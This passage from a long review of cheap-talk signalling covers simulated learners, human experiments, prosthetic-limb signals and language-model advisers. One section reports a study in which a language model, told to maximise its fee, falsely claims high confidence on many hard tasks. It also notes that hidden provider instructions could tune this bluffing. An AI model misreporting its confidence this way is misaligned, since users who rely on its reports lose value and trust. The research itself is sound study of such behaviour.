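1. The arm sees how much rest its motors need and sends a message, usually the one with the highest estimate for that state.
2. The person sees only the message and chooses a rest in the same way.
3. Each of them receives a reward and moves the estimate it has just used a tenth of the way towards that reward.

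Calvano and colleagues' sender updates its estimates in the same way, but here the person also has to learn this way. If the person rests the arm for 30 minutes after message 4 and the motors turn out to have needed 48, only the person's estimate for a 30-minute rest after that message changes. The person has to try a 48-minute rest after message 4 to learn what it is worth.

Both parties explore a lot at first and hardly at all by the end. Neither remembers earlier rounds, so reputation plays no part. Condorelli and Furlan therefore interpret the results as describing a large population whose members meet anonymously. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. Each run could last up to ten million rounds, but most needed fewer than one million. An arm that sent a thousand messages a day would take just under three years to send a million.

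### How much information survives

All the main simulations settled, and most ended at an exact equilibrium. The exceptions were at biases near 0.1 and 0.3, where the set of possible equilibria changes. Even there, neither party could have gained much by switching to its best response.

The table shows the most informative code that can last at each level of bias. The last column gives the information in the messages as a share of what fully honest messages would convey.

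| Bias b | Lengths that share a message | Person's loss | Information conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | None | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 12–24; 36–60 | 0.0167 | 56% |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0–12; 24–60 | 0.0367 | 36% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 12–60 | 0.0667 | 25% |
| Above 0.3 | All | 0.1167 | 0% |

The learners' messages became steadily less informative as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pair settled on either the best code for its bias or the second-best, which becomes the best at a somewhat higher bias. So at a bias slightly below 0.15, or nine minutes, a pair might use two messages although three were possible.

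The shortfall was larger when interests were closer. Full honesty can last at any bias up to 0.1, but the learners reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. At a bias of about 0.05, or three minutes, they had already dropped to the three-message code in the table's second row. Compared with that code, full honesty would have lowered each party's loss by 0.0167.

Condorelli and Furlan suggest that the pair drops to a coarser code when the sender is nearly indifferent between the two. This can't be true of the sender's average reward. With squared losses, the arm's average loss exceeds the person's by b² in every equilibrium, so the finer code is worth the same to the arm at every bias. What does shrink is the advantage of honesty in a particular state. An honest arm loses b², and one that claims the next length up loses (0.2 − b)², so honesty is ahead by

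(0.2 − b)² − b² = 0.04 − 0.4b

This advantage is 0.036 when b is 0.01, 0.02 when b is 0.05, and only 0.004 when b is 0.09. A learner could easily miss such a small advantage when its estimates are rough and its partner is still experimenting. That would also explain why longer exploration brought the pairs closer to the best equilibrium.

The main pattern held when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of states, messages and actions, or replaced the squared losses with other kinds. But when they made low states more common than high ones, the sender did better than under babbling and the receiver did worse, which they could not explain. The receiver could have earned more by ignoring every message and always taking the same action. It didn't learn to do this, although Pilarski and colleagues expected a receiver to ignore signals that don't further its goals. Condorelli and Furlan suspect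 that ties between equally good actions are responsible.

### Why these learners settle

When the bias exceeds a minute and a half, the code in Calvano and colleagues' model never settles. Neither study tests why their results differ, but their designs suggest an explanation.

Exploration never ends in Calvano and colleagues' model, so a message the arm otherwise doesn't use keeps getting it a rest of about 30 minutes, which gives it an incentive to depart from its code. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, exploration fades to nothing. Once the arm stops sending a message, the person's estimates for that message no longer change, so if the person's last response to it was unattractive to the arm, that response stays unattractive.

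The person's limited choice of rests probably helps too. Calvano and colleagues' receiver adjusts to the slightest difference between two synonyms, which gives the sender a reason to widen that difference. A person choosing among eleven rests will keep choosing the same one until another looks better, so small differences don't change the choice.

These pairs stopped changing at or near an equilibrium, which is more informative than the fact that they stopped, since any pair eventually will if exploration ends. Settling isn't necessarily an advantage, however. Calvano and colleagues' sender never settled, yet both parties did better than in the best equilibrium, and so better than they could have done by settling at one.

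### Negotiators with nothing to say

Earlier simulations had suggested that learners with separate goals wouldn't communicate at all. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network had its own private values for the items. The two took turns making offers until one accepted. If time ran out first, both got nothing.

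The researchers varied the agents' rewards and how they could communicate. A selfish agent's reward was the value of its own share, while a prosocial agent's reward was the total value of both shares. The agents had a channel for showing each other their offers, a channel for free-form strings of symbols, both, or neither. The free-form messages were cheap talk, but an offer was binding if the other agent accepted it. The table gives the value each kind of pair achieved, as a fraction of the highest possible total.

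| Agents | No channel | Free-form messages | Free-form messages and visible offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Free-form messages didn't help the selfish agents, which mostly repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues trained another network to guess the agents' private values from the messages. For selfish pairs, it was right 21% of the time for the first agent to move and 25% for the second, compared with 20% for guessing without the messages. For prosocial pairs, it was right 26% of the time for the first agent and 81% for the second. The second agent was apparently reporting its values so that the first could work out the best division.

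Even the prosocial pairs gained only 0.04 from talking. When both agents receive their combined reward, a crude rule, such as letting one agent take everything it values, does well without any talking.

Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. They also read Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests differ by a finite amount, which overstates their result. In the rest-length example, two messages can remain in use at any bias below a quarter of an hour.

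Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, showed that the failure was not general. They placed the two parties' ideal actions on a circle and varied the distance between them. Neural networks with partly opposed interests learned to communicate, though they communicated less as the distance grew and their policies never settled. We can tell how close Condorelli and Furlan's learners came to the best equilibrium, but not how close these networks came, because nobody has worked out the equilibria of the circle game.

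Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game and found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. With a slight change to the game, selfish agents communicated too. This is probably the most direct support from simulations for Pilarski and colleagues' argument, but the field has mostly studied agents with a common goal. The 2024 survey *Emergent Language* found only one study in which agents competed without any common goal.

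### Telling communication from its appearance

Messages can look meaningful without having any effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or is about to do. Positive listening means the messages an agent receives change how it acts.

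Pairs of neural networks learned to play games in which both agents exchanged messages and then acted simultaneously. The rewards for each combination of actions changed at random every round, and both agents could see them. One agent's messages came to predict its next action well, as if it were announcing its plans.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The original messages could no longer influence the other agent, but they still predicted the sender's actions about as well. In games where each agent had two actions, the researchers' measure of the link between messages and the sender's actions was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 with intact ones. Even when messages arrived intact, changing one had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of these games, and in 99.9% of games where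 each agent had eight actions.

The link was a by-product of how the researchers had built the agents. Each agent used the same network layers to choose its action and its message, so the message carried information about the action. When the researchers gave the two tasks separate networks, the measure fell to 0.028. The other agent also had little reason to use the message, because it could predict its partner's action about as well from the rewards alone. Similarly, the sound of an arm's motors starting up can predict its next movement even if the wearer never uses that information.

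Listening can also occur without signalling. Drivers at a crossroads obey a traffic light that has no information about who is in a hurry, and they all benefit because it keeps them from all crossing at the same time. A person who rested the arm whenever it emitted a random beep would also be listening, but would be worse off.

To test for listening, Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed, swap the message, and measure how much the probability of each action changes. Suppose an arm plays two tones equally often, and the person rests it 90% of the time after tone 1 and 20% after tone 2. The tones then carry 0.40 bits of information about the person's action, of a possible 1. If the person rests the arm 55% of the time after either tone, the tones carry no information. The situation must stay fixed because a person might rest the arm after tone 1 when sitting and after tone 2 when walking.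 Averaged over both situations, the tones would appear to have no effect.

Switching off the channel is a less reliable test. A neural network may perform worse without messages just because it has never had to act without them, even if they carried no useful information.

A pair can pass both tests without either party gaining, as when the person reads the arm's two-tone code backwards.

### Rewarding signalling and listening directly

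A sender learns to signal only if the receiver listens, and a receiver learns to listen only if the signals mean something. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the receiver responds to even slightly meaningful signals, which is enough to start communication. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this may not work if the receiver has a single best action without messages.

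Suppose the motors are cool nine times in ten. A tone that raises the chance that they are hot from 10% to 30% is informative, but the person should still carry on. The arm therefore gets no reward for starting to signal and has no incentive to make the tone more reliable.

Eccles and colleagues dealt with this by adding two rewards during training. The first rewarded the speaker for sending messages that varied a lot overall but were fairly predictable from what it had seen. The second rewarded the listener for making choices that depended on the message. They calculated this listening reward by adding up how much each action's probability changed when the message was blanked out. If a tone raises the probability of resting from 50% to 90%, the probability of carrying on falls from 50% to 10%, and the listening reward is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

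They tried these rewards on two tasks in which both agents had the same goal. In one, the speaker saw a handwritten digit, the listener saw another, and the listener had to give their sum. Without communication, the listener could be right only one time in ten. In the other, one agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but not reach it, while its partner could reach the treasure but saw only its own immediate surroundings. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the pair learned to communicate usefully.

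| Extra reward | Adding digits | Finding treasure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| For listening | 88% | 64% |
| For signalling | 98% | 84% |
| For both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues found that rewarding either signalling or listening alone was enough for most pairs to start communicating. When they rewarded only listening, the speaker benefited from the channel first, because its messages now had some effect. The listener benefited first when they rewarded only signalling.

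Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener didn't work in any of the 50 runs with digits. For a given listener, the most influential message can be the same whatever the speaker has seen. An arm rewarded only for changing what its owner does might settle on one alarming buzz and use it for everything.

If a sender follows the advice to vary its signals until both sides gain, but varies them at random, the receiver has nothing to learn from. The signalling reward makes the sender vary its messages according to what it knows, even before it has evidence that this helps. A designer can build this reward into an arm, but can only encourage the person to listen to the arm's signals.

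The extra rewards didn't guarantee a good code. In a typical successful run of the treasure task, the first agent reported only whether there was treasure in the rightmost tunnel. If there wasn't, its partner had to search the other three. Eccles and colleagues also warn that both rewards could make an agent easier to exploit when interests differ, since an agent trained to respond to messages will also respond to misleading ones.

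### Messages that take effort

In all these simulations, sending a message did not reduce the reward, so the learners had no reason to be brief. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes an experiment in which neural networks had to communicate about inputs that varied widely in frequency. The networks gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, whereas human languages tend to give frequent meanings short words. Longer messages are easier to tell apart, and the networks' reward did not penalise length.

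If the motors are cool nine times in ten, an arm that uses five beeps for cool and one for hot averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 beeps per report. Swapping the two messages would reduce the average to 1.4. A small penalty for each beep would make the shorter code more rewarding for the arm.

The timing of the penalty for sounding a tone matters, though. When hot and cool are equally common and the person doesn't yet understand the tones, the arm receives an average reward of 0.5 if it stays silent and 0.5 − c if it sounds a tone with penalty c. It may therefore learn to stay silent before the person can learn what the tones mean. A designer can avoid this by adding the penalty only once the person responds reliably. This isn't possible for the person's muscle signals, which take effort from the first day.

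### Success without shared meaning

Even a pair that succeeds every time may not agree on what its signals mean. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, simulated agents that take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees the state but never the action, and the receiver sees its own action but never the state. Both always get the same reward, and both see it. The researchers intended this as an extreme case of people and machines perceiving the world very differently.

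Suppose agents A and B use the two tones. When A sends tone 1, it means the motors are hot, and B correctly rests. When B sends tone 1, it means the motors are cool, and A correctly carries on. Every exchange succeeds, even though each agent uses tone 1 to mean one thing when sending and the opposite when receiving. Neither agent can discover the mismatch, because neither sees the other's half of the exchange.

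In the simulations, every group of agents learned to earn the highest possible reward, but some did so with mismatched codes of this kind. When Kondylidis and colleagues then introduced new partners, agents with mismatched codes could not coordinate reliably with them. In the example above, a newcomer would have to treat tone 1 as hot when A sends it and cool when B does, but these agents keep no record of who sent a signal.

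The mismatch didn't arise when at least three agents had all interacted with one another from the start. If C receives signals from both A and B and reads them in only one way, A and B have to use the same code. The same argument applies to every other pair, so all three end up sending and reading signals in the same way. Lazaridou and Baroni report a similar result for neural networks, in which adding a third agent was enough to turn two private codes into a shared one.

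A person and an arm are less likely to have this problem because the person sends muscle signals and the arm sends tones, so they never use the same signal in both directions. But their success with each other is weak evidence that a new user would understand the arm's tones, or that a replacement arm would respond correctly to the person's muscle signals. Clinic staff could test the arm's tones on someone else before the person comes to depend on them.

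## Experiments with people and language models as advisers

The learners in the simulations began with messages that had no meaning, but people and language models already share a language and bring habits of honesty, exaggeration and trust to the game. These habits can make communication better or worse for both sides than equilibrium theory predicts.

### People reveal more than theory allows

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. In each round a computer drew one of the states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender. The sender sent the receiver one of these numbers, or asked the computer to pick at random from several. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned, in points,

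110 − 10 × |state − action|^1.4

The sender's payoff followed the same formula, except that its ideal action exceeded the state by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. In state 7 with a bias of 2, action 7 gave the receiver 110 points and the sender 84, and action 9 gave them the reverse. Both players knew the bias. No two students met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

The table compares the students' average payoffs with two benchmarks. The first is what they would have earned if receivers had ignored every message and always chosen 5, which follows from the payoff formula. The second is what they would have earned in the most informative equilibrium.

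| Bias | Correlation of state and message (equilibrium / observed) | Sender's payoff (messages ignored / equilibrium / observed) | Receiver's payoff (messages ignored / equilibrium / observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 70.5 / 106.2 / 99.1 | 71.6 / 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 67.2 / 89.5 / 88.8 | 71.6 / 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 60.9 / 72.4 / 75.0 | 71.6 / 87.4 / 83.7 |
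| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 29.5 / 29.5 / 36.9 | 71.6 / 71.6 / 65.8 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But at the three larger biases they stayed more informative than any equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication.

At the three smaller biases, both sides did much better than they would have if receivers had ignored the messages. At a bias of 4, only the senders gained. Receivers lost almost 6 points by listening, although the messages contained useful information. Senders sent "9" in 332 of the 580 rounds. The state in those rounds averaged 6.0 and the receivers' action averaged 6.6, so receivers discounted the exaggeration, but not by enough.

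For one session at this bias, Cai and Wang calculated that a receiver who believed every message would have averaged 58.2 points, and one who ignored them all 71.6. A receiver who knew how senders actually behaved could have averaged 76.6. Receivers could therefore have gained from the messages, but as a group they did not. Pilarski and colleagues would expect a receiver that loses by listening to learn to stop, but these receivers did not, and payoffs showed no trend over the session's 31 rounds. Cai and Wang contrast this with an earlier experiment that ran for 60 rounds and showed players how other pairs were doing. In that experiment, senders came to reveal less and receivers became less gullible.

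Overcommunication can also benefit both sides. One session used an exponent of 1.2 in the payoff formula, which reduced the penalty for large errors. When the sender's bias was 2, senders averaged 85.8 points, compared with 80.1 in equilibrium, and receivers averaged 94.9, compared with 91.1.

### Honesty or limited reasoning

Some economists explain overcommunication by a dislike of lying. Others think it happens because people reason only a few steps ahead. In this account, the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender one step ahead reports the state plus the bias, and a receiver one step ahead subtracts the bias from the message. With a bias of 4, a sender two steps ahead always says "9", and a receiver two steps ahead always chooses 5.

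Cai and Wang could fit most of the 32 students in the long session into this scheme. As senders, two were truthful, eight added the bias and ten nearly always said "9". Another four came closest to the best possible response to the receivers they faced, and eight fitted no type. The fit doesn't establish why people behaved as they did, because a truthful sender might be naive or might value honesty. A model in which people understand the game but make mistakes, less often when a mistake would lose them more, also reproduced the pattern of communication fairly well. Cai and Wang could largely rule out deference to experts as an explanation, because the results hardly changed when they gave senders a reading of the state that was wrong some of the time.

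Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested the two main explanations against each other. A sender saw blue or green, each equally likely, and told the receiver which it was, or said that it could be either. The receiver chose one of three actions. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Receiver's action | Sender saw blue | Sender saw green |
|---|---|---|
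| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

If receivers believed the messages, a sender who saw green would earn 10 by saying "green" and 30 by saying "blue". Messages therefore carry no information in equilibrium, and the receiver always chooses Z. But a sender who sees blue and expects to be believed earns the most by telling the truth, so a sender can send an honest message without having an honest character.

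To find out what players were thinking, Lafky and colleagues put them in teams of two and recorded the advice that teammates gave each other. Most senders chose the best response to what they expected receivers to do, but their expectations did not match equilibrium behaviour. The same people also did a task in which they could lie to the experimenter with no other player involved. Their honesty in that task poorly predicted their honesty in the game. It also made no difference whether they knew that their opponent would be paid for the round, which suggests that concern for the other player had little influence.

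This favours limited reasoning, as does Hsieh and Wang's replication in Taiwan, *Cheap Talk Games* (2016). It found overcommunication in the usual game with five states, but play was closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three. If people overcommunicate because the game is hard to think through, they may stop giving the extra information once they understand the game better. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders with private aims advised one receiver. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down.

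### A machine that proposes a plan and keeps to it

A message can also be about what the sender intends to do. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, built a learning algorithm called S# that exchanges such messages with people. They tested it in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

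S# begins by working out a set of strategies for the game, which Crandall and colleagues call experts. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It estimates the highest payoff each expert could achieve, and keeps the experts that could reach its current target.
2. From these, it keeps the experts whose plans fit its partner's last proposal. If none fits, it disregards the proposal.
3. It picks one of the remaining experts, follows it for several rounds, and sends messages from a fixed list that describe what that expert is doing.
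4. It adjusts its target according to the payoff it received.

The second step implements Pilarski and colleagues' account of the receiver, since S# acts on a proposal only if doing so could serve its own goal. The third step links S#'s messages to what it is about to do. Most learning algorithms can't make this link because nothing inside them corresponds to a plan that a person would understand.

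In the main study, 66 people played three repeated games against each other and against S#, without knowing which kind of partner they had. Neither kind of pair cooperated often without messages, but the rate of mutual cooperation doubled for both when players could exchange them. People rated S#'s messages about as useful as a human partner's, and many couldn't tell S# from a person, even though S# used more threats and expressions of hostility and people used more praise.

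The messages helped partly because pairs who could talk reached mutual cooperation sooner. S# also gave its partners good reason to keep listening, since it usually carried out the plans it proposed and rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established. Many people abandoned established cooperation, nearly always to their own disadvantage, and a sizeable number broke promises. Two copies of S# therefore cooperated more than two people did. Crandall and colleagues estimated that this difference would have nearly disappeared if people had been as loyal and truthful as S#.

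This experiment is the closest in this section to Pilarski and colleagues' picture of two goal-seeking partners who adapt to each other. Both sides gained from messages that had no direct effect on rewards, at least in games that reward cooperation. But S#'s designers made its messages follow from its plans. It didn't learn by trial and error that doing what it said was worthwhile. This is more like the commitments discussed earlier than a search for better signals.

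### Language models that announce their bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave Crawford and Sobel's game to eight language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received the state θ, its bias b and the usual squared losses, then wrote a short message. The researchers used five biases from 0 to 0.12 and 200 states for each combination of model, bias and wording, and collected 39,569 messages.

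The models stated the true number plus their bias, rather than keeping quiet or grouping states into intervals. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of θ + 0.01. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarises 25 years of experiments and describes people doing something similar, with senders simply adding an amount to the state.

The table gives information on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full disclosure). The equilibrium losses follow from the interval formula given earlier. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which too often failed to answer in the required format.

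| Bias b | Information, best equilibrium | Information, models | Sender's loss, best equilibrium | Sender's loss, models (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The senders did much better than in equilibrium, and the receiver gained by about the same amount. These gains depend on the receiver, which was a statistical rule rather than a person or another model. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted the rule to each sender's messages after collecting them, and it learned to subtract the bias, so exaggerating didn't mislead the receiver or help the sender.

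A trusting receiver would have taken the reports at face value and given the sender the action it wanted. A receiver that always subtracted b would have set off the escalation that rules out full disclosure in equilibrium. Neither could happen here, because the models had finished training before the game began and each answered without seeing how the receiver responded. The experiment therefore measures the code a model starts with, not whether that code would last between two parties who both adapt, as the learners trained inside the game did.

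Hasani Balyani and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt while keeping the payoffs the same. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. The choice of prompt made a negligible difference, so the models were open even when they weren't asked to be honest, and even when they were told to maximise their own payoff.

The models did change their behaviour when a more specific prompt stated how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The four models that reason at length before answering then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. With a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed two of its cuts at 0.1803 and 0.5118; the theoretical values are 0.18 and 0.51.

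The formula is a textbook result, so the models may have remembered it. To check whether they were just obeying the prompt, the researchers gave them an interval count that no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the correct intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models hardly ever did.

Following the theory usually made the models' results worse. In 29 of 32 comparisons, telling a model the number of intervals increased its own loss, because a receiver that had already worked out the sender's habits would have done better with the exact number. The models didn't mention intervals in the ordinary prompts, but this is weak evidence of honesty, because there was never a situation in the game where being vague would have reduced their loss.

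The study's original decoding rule took the first number in each message as a point on the scale, so it decoded "Interval 7" as the value 7. GPT-5.5 therefore seemed to convey very little in a condition where it was naming the theoretical intervals to six decimal places. The researchers found the mistake only by reading the messages. A person who misunderstood the format of a machine's reports could give up on a good signal in the same way.

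### Messages that make play steadier

Two studies from one research group let language models talk to each other before acting. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models were Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Half the pairs exchanged a one-sentence, non-binding message before each round. The prompts described the game neutrally or as one of five situations, such as a business deal or international relations, and the models played 100 games for each combination.

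Lorè and Heydari measured how far the average cooperation rate deviated from a smooth curve over the ten rounds. For Qwen in the business setting, this error fell from 0.41 to 0.005 when the models could communicate. It fell for most, but not all, combinations of model and setting. A low error doesn't show that either player benefited, since the cooperation rate is also steady when both players always defect.

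The larger follow-up, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), did look at payoffs. It used the same four models in 19,200 pairs and added three games. In every game the four possible payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Only their order changed, so the players' interests ranged from sharply conflicting to fully aligned.

Models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. This drop was statistically clear in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, while five combinations showed a clear increase. Average payoffs rose with messages by 0.40 to 1.04 points per player per round, depending on the game. Because the games are symmetric, both players gained on average.

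But the messages may not have solved a problem of conflicting interests. Without them, Qwen switched its action after every round in 91.5% of cases, and Granite in 83.2%. They did this even in the game Harmony, where one action is better whatever the other player does. Two players who both stick to that action earn 5 points each per round, but if they switch back and forth together, they average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. A message that broke this habit would raise both payoffs without giving either player any information it needed.

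The content of the messages also seems to have had some effect. Lorè and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon that distinguishes messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones. When they removed this pattern while the models chose their actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching increased. Within a game, each model could react to its partner's earlier moves, which the senders in the benchmark could not do. But the models learned nothing lasting from those moves, so the improvement reflects how these particular models respond to text and doesn't show two parties finding better signals.

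### A machine that reports its own confidence

A person deciding whether to hand a task to a machine needs to know how likely the machine is to get it right. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model a machine that has this information and may misreport it.

In their main example, a finished task is worth 1 to the person. Doing it herself always works but takes effort worth 0.5, leaving her with 0.5. Delegating costs a fee of 0.1. The machine succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and only the machine knows whether a task is easy or hard. Delegating is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 for an easy task and 0.05 for a hard one, so she should delegate only the easy ones. The machine earns the fee whether or not it succeeds, and she sees how well it did only if she delegates.

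The person does not know whether the machine is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of its tasks are easy) or less able (20% are easy). The game has two rounds, and what happens in the first affects whether she trusts the machine in the second.

Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If every machine reported honestly, the person would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report and keep trusting the machine. A strategic machine could then claim high confidence on a hard task without risking its reputation.

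How often it bluffs depends on how much it values the second round. Suppose one failure would end the person's trust but a success would not. If the first round has weight δ and the second 1 − δ, a bluff on a hard task gains δ × 0.1 now and has an 85% chance of losing (1 − δ) × 0.1 later. Bluffing on every hard task pays when

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

or when δ is above 0.46. A more patient machine bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. If the person's trust is strong enough to survive a failure, even a very patient machine bluffs every time. A good reputation therefore protects the machine more than the person.

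The researchers then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the machine's role. They told the model that it was strategic and able, and whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%, so a false report couldn't be an honest mistake. Across 4,000 requests, which varied δ and the person's beliefs, the model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the best strategy was to bluff on every hard task, it did so 72% of the time. This may be because it underestimated how likely the person was to accept a confident report. Its payoff estimates put that chance at 68% on average, in situations where she would always accept.

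If the person delegates whenever the reported confidence is high, simple arithmetic gives the effect on each side in a single round. Her gain is relative to doing every task herself.

| How the machine reports | Able: person's gain | Able: machine's fee | Less able: person's gain | Less able: machine's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| As gpt-oss-120b did | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.15 | 0.06 |
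| Always confident | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.10 |

Both sides gain from an able machine's reports, even when every report is confident. When a less able machine bluffs, its fee more than triples and the person ends up worse off than with no machine. In the last round, a strategic machine always claims confidence because it has no reputation to protect. Over the two rounds, the person gains about 0.26 from a strategic machine that is able and loses about 0.46 with one that is less able. Arghal and colleagues report that if every machine is strategic, she should trust confident reports only if more than 64% of machines are able.

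Across all the beliefs tested, with some machines honest, bluffing deprived a trusting person of 68% of what she could have gained from honest reports. If she knew exactly how the machine bluffs, she would recover less than a third of that loss. She can't recover the rest because the report no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones.

In place of a real person, the calculations use a formula that updates beliefs perfectly, using only the information the rules allow. A real user might catch a bluff from other clues, or might keep trusting the machine for too long, as the students who listened to inflated messages did. The model was instructed to maximise its fee, so the 56% isn't an estimate of how often it would bluff without that instruction.

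The incentive also affected reports about real tasks. Arghal and colleagues gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions and asked how confident it was, with and without the game. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points without the game and by 19 points with it. The game also reduced the difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers from 29 points to 14.

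The wording of the request mattered more here than in the benchmark with biased advisers. Across five versions that described the game in varying detail, the rate of bluffing on hard tasks ranged from 56% to 86%. It was lowest when the model had to write down the payoff it expected from each report before choosing one. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could raise or lower the rate with instructions that the user never sees.

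## Experiments in which a machine signals to the person using it

The language models in the last section gave advice in words. An artificial limb can usually only buzz or beep, and its wearer has to learn what the signal means. Between 2014 and 2024, a group centred on the University of Alberta tested such signals on people. The group includes several of the researchers who argued that lasting communication must benefit both sides. Their experiments come close to a direct test of that argument, but only of its claim that the person benefits.

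### Turning a prediction into a buzz

Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food was coming. Their salivation was a built-in response, and learning changed only its timing. In *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) use the term Pavlovian signalling for a similar process in a machine, which learns a prediction that a fixed rule then turns into a signal for someone else. They see this as a stepping stone between signals that designers fix completely and codes that both parties learn from scratch.

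The prediction is a general value function. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, an ordinary value function estimates how much reward lies ahead. A general value function does the same for any quantity the machine can measure, such as the load on a motor. The designer specifies it with three choices:

- the cumulant C, which is the quantity to add up at each step;
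- the discount γ, between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of everything later in the sum, so that a γ of 0 ends the sum;
- the policy π, which is the behaviour that the prediction assumes.

The total to predict at time t is

Gₜ = Cₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁Cₜ₊₂ + γₜ₊₁γₜ₊₂Cₜ₊₃ + …

and the general value function is the average of this total, given the current state and the policy.

The machine doesn't have to wait for the whole sum before it learns something. With temporal-difference learning, it compares its prediction in one state, s, with what it knows one step later, in state s′:

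new V(s) = old V(s) + α × [C + γ × V(s′) − old V(s)]

V is the machine's current estimate, α is the learning rate, and the part in square brackets is the prediction error. Pilarski and colleagues used a version that also passes part of each error back to the states just before s, which speeds up learning.

Finally, the machine compares the prediction with a threshold and sends one bit, buzz or no buzz. The designer's choices determine what a buzz represents in the machine. The receiver may not know any of these choices but can learn from experience what tends to follow a buzz.

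### A countdown with a threshold of 3

Suppose a cold wind blows for two steps and stops for eight, in a repeating cycle. The machine senses only whether the wind is blowing, but it can count the steps since the wind stopped. To make it predict the time until the next gust, the designer sets C to 1 at every step. The discount γ is 0 when the wind is blowing and 1 otherwise, so the sum grows by one per step until the gust arrives. With a threshold of 3, the machine buzzes whenever the prediction is 3 or less.

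| Calm step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Buzz | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the predictions start at 0, so an untrained machine buzzes constantly. Suppose that after some learning its prediction is 2.95 at step 5 and 2.75 at step 6. It still buzzes at step 5, which is one step too early. When the next step passes without wind, a learning rate of 0.1 gives

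2.95 + 0.1 × (1 + 2.75 − 2.95) = 3.03

In the next cycle, the machine therefore stays quiet at step 5. The prediction keeps rising towards the correct value of 4.

### A learner that can't tell the time

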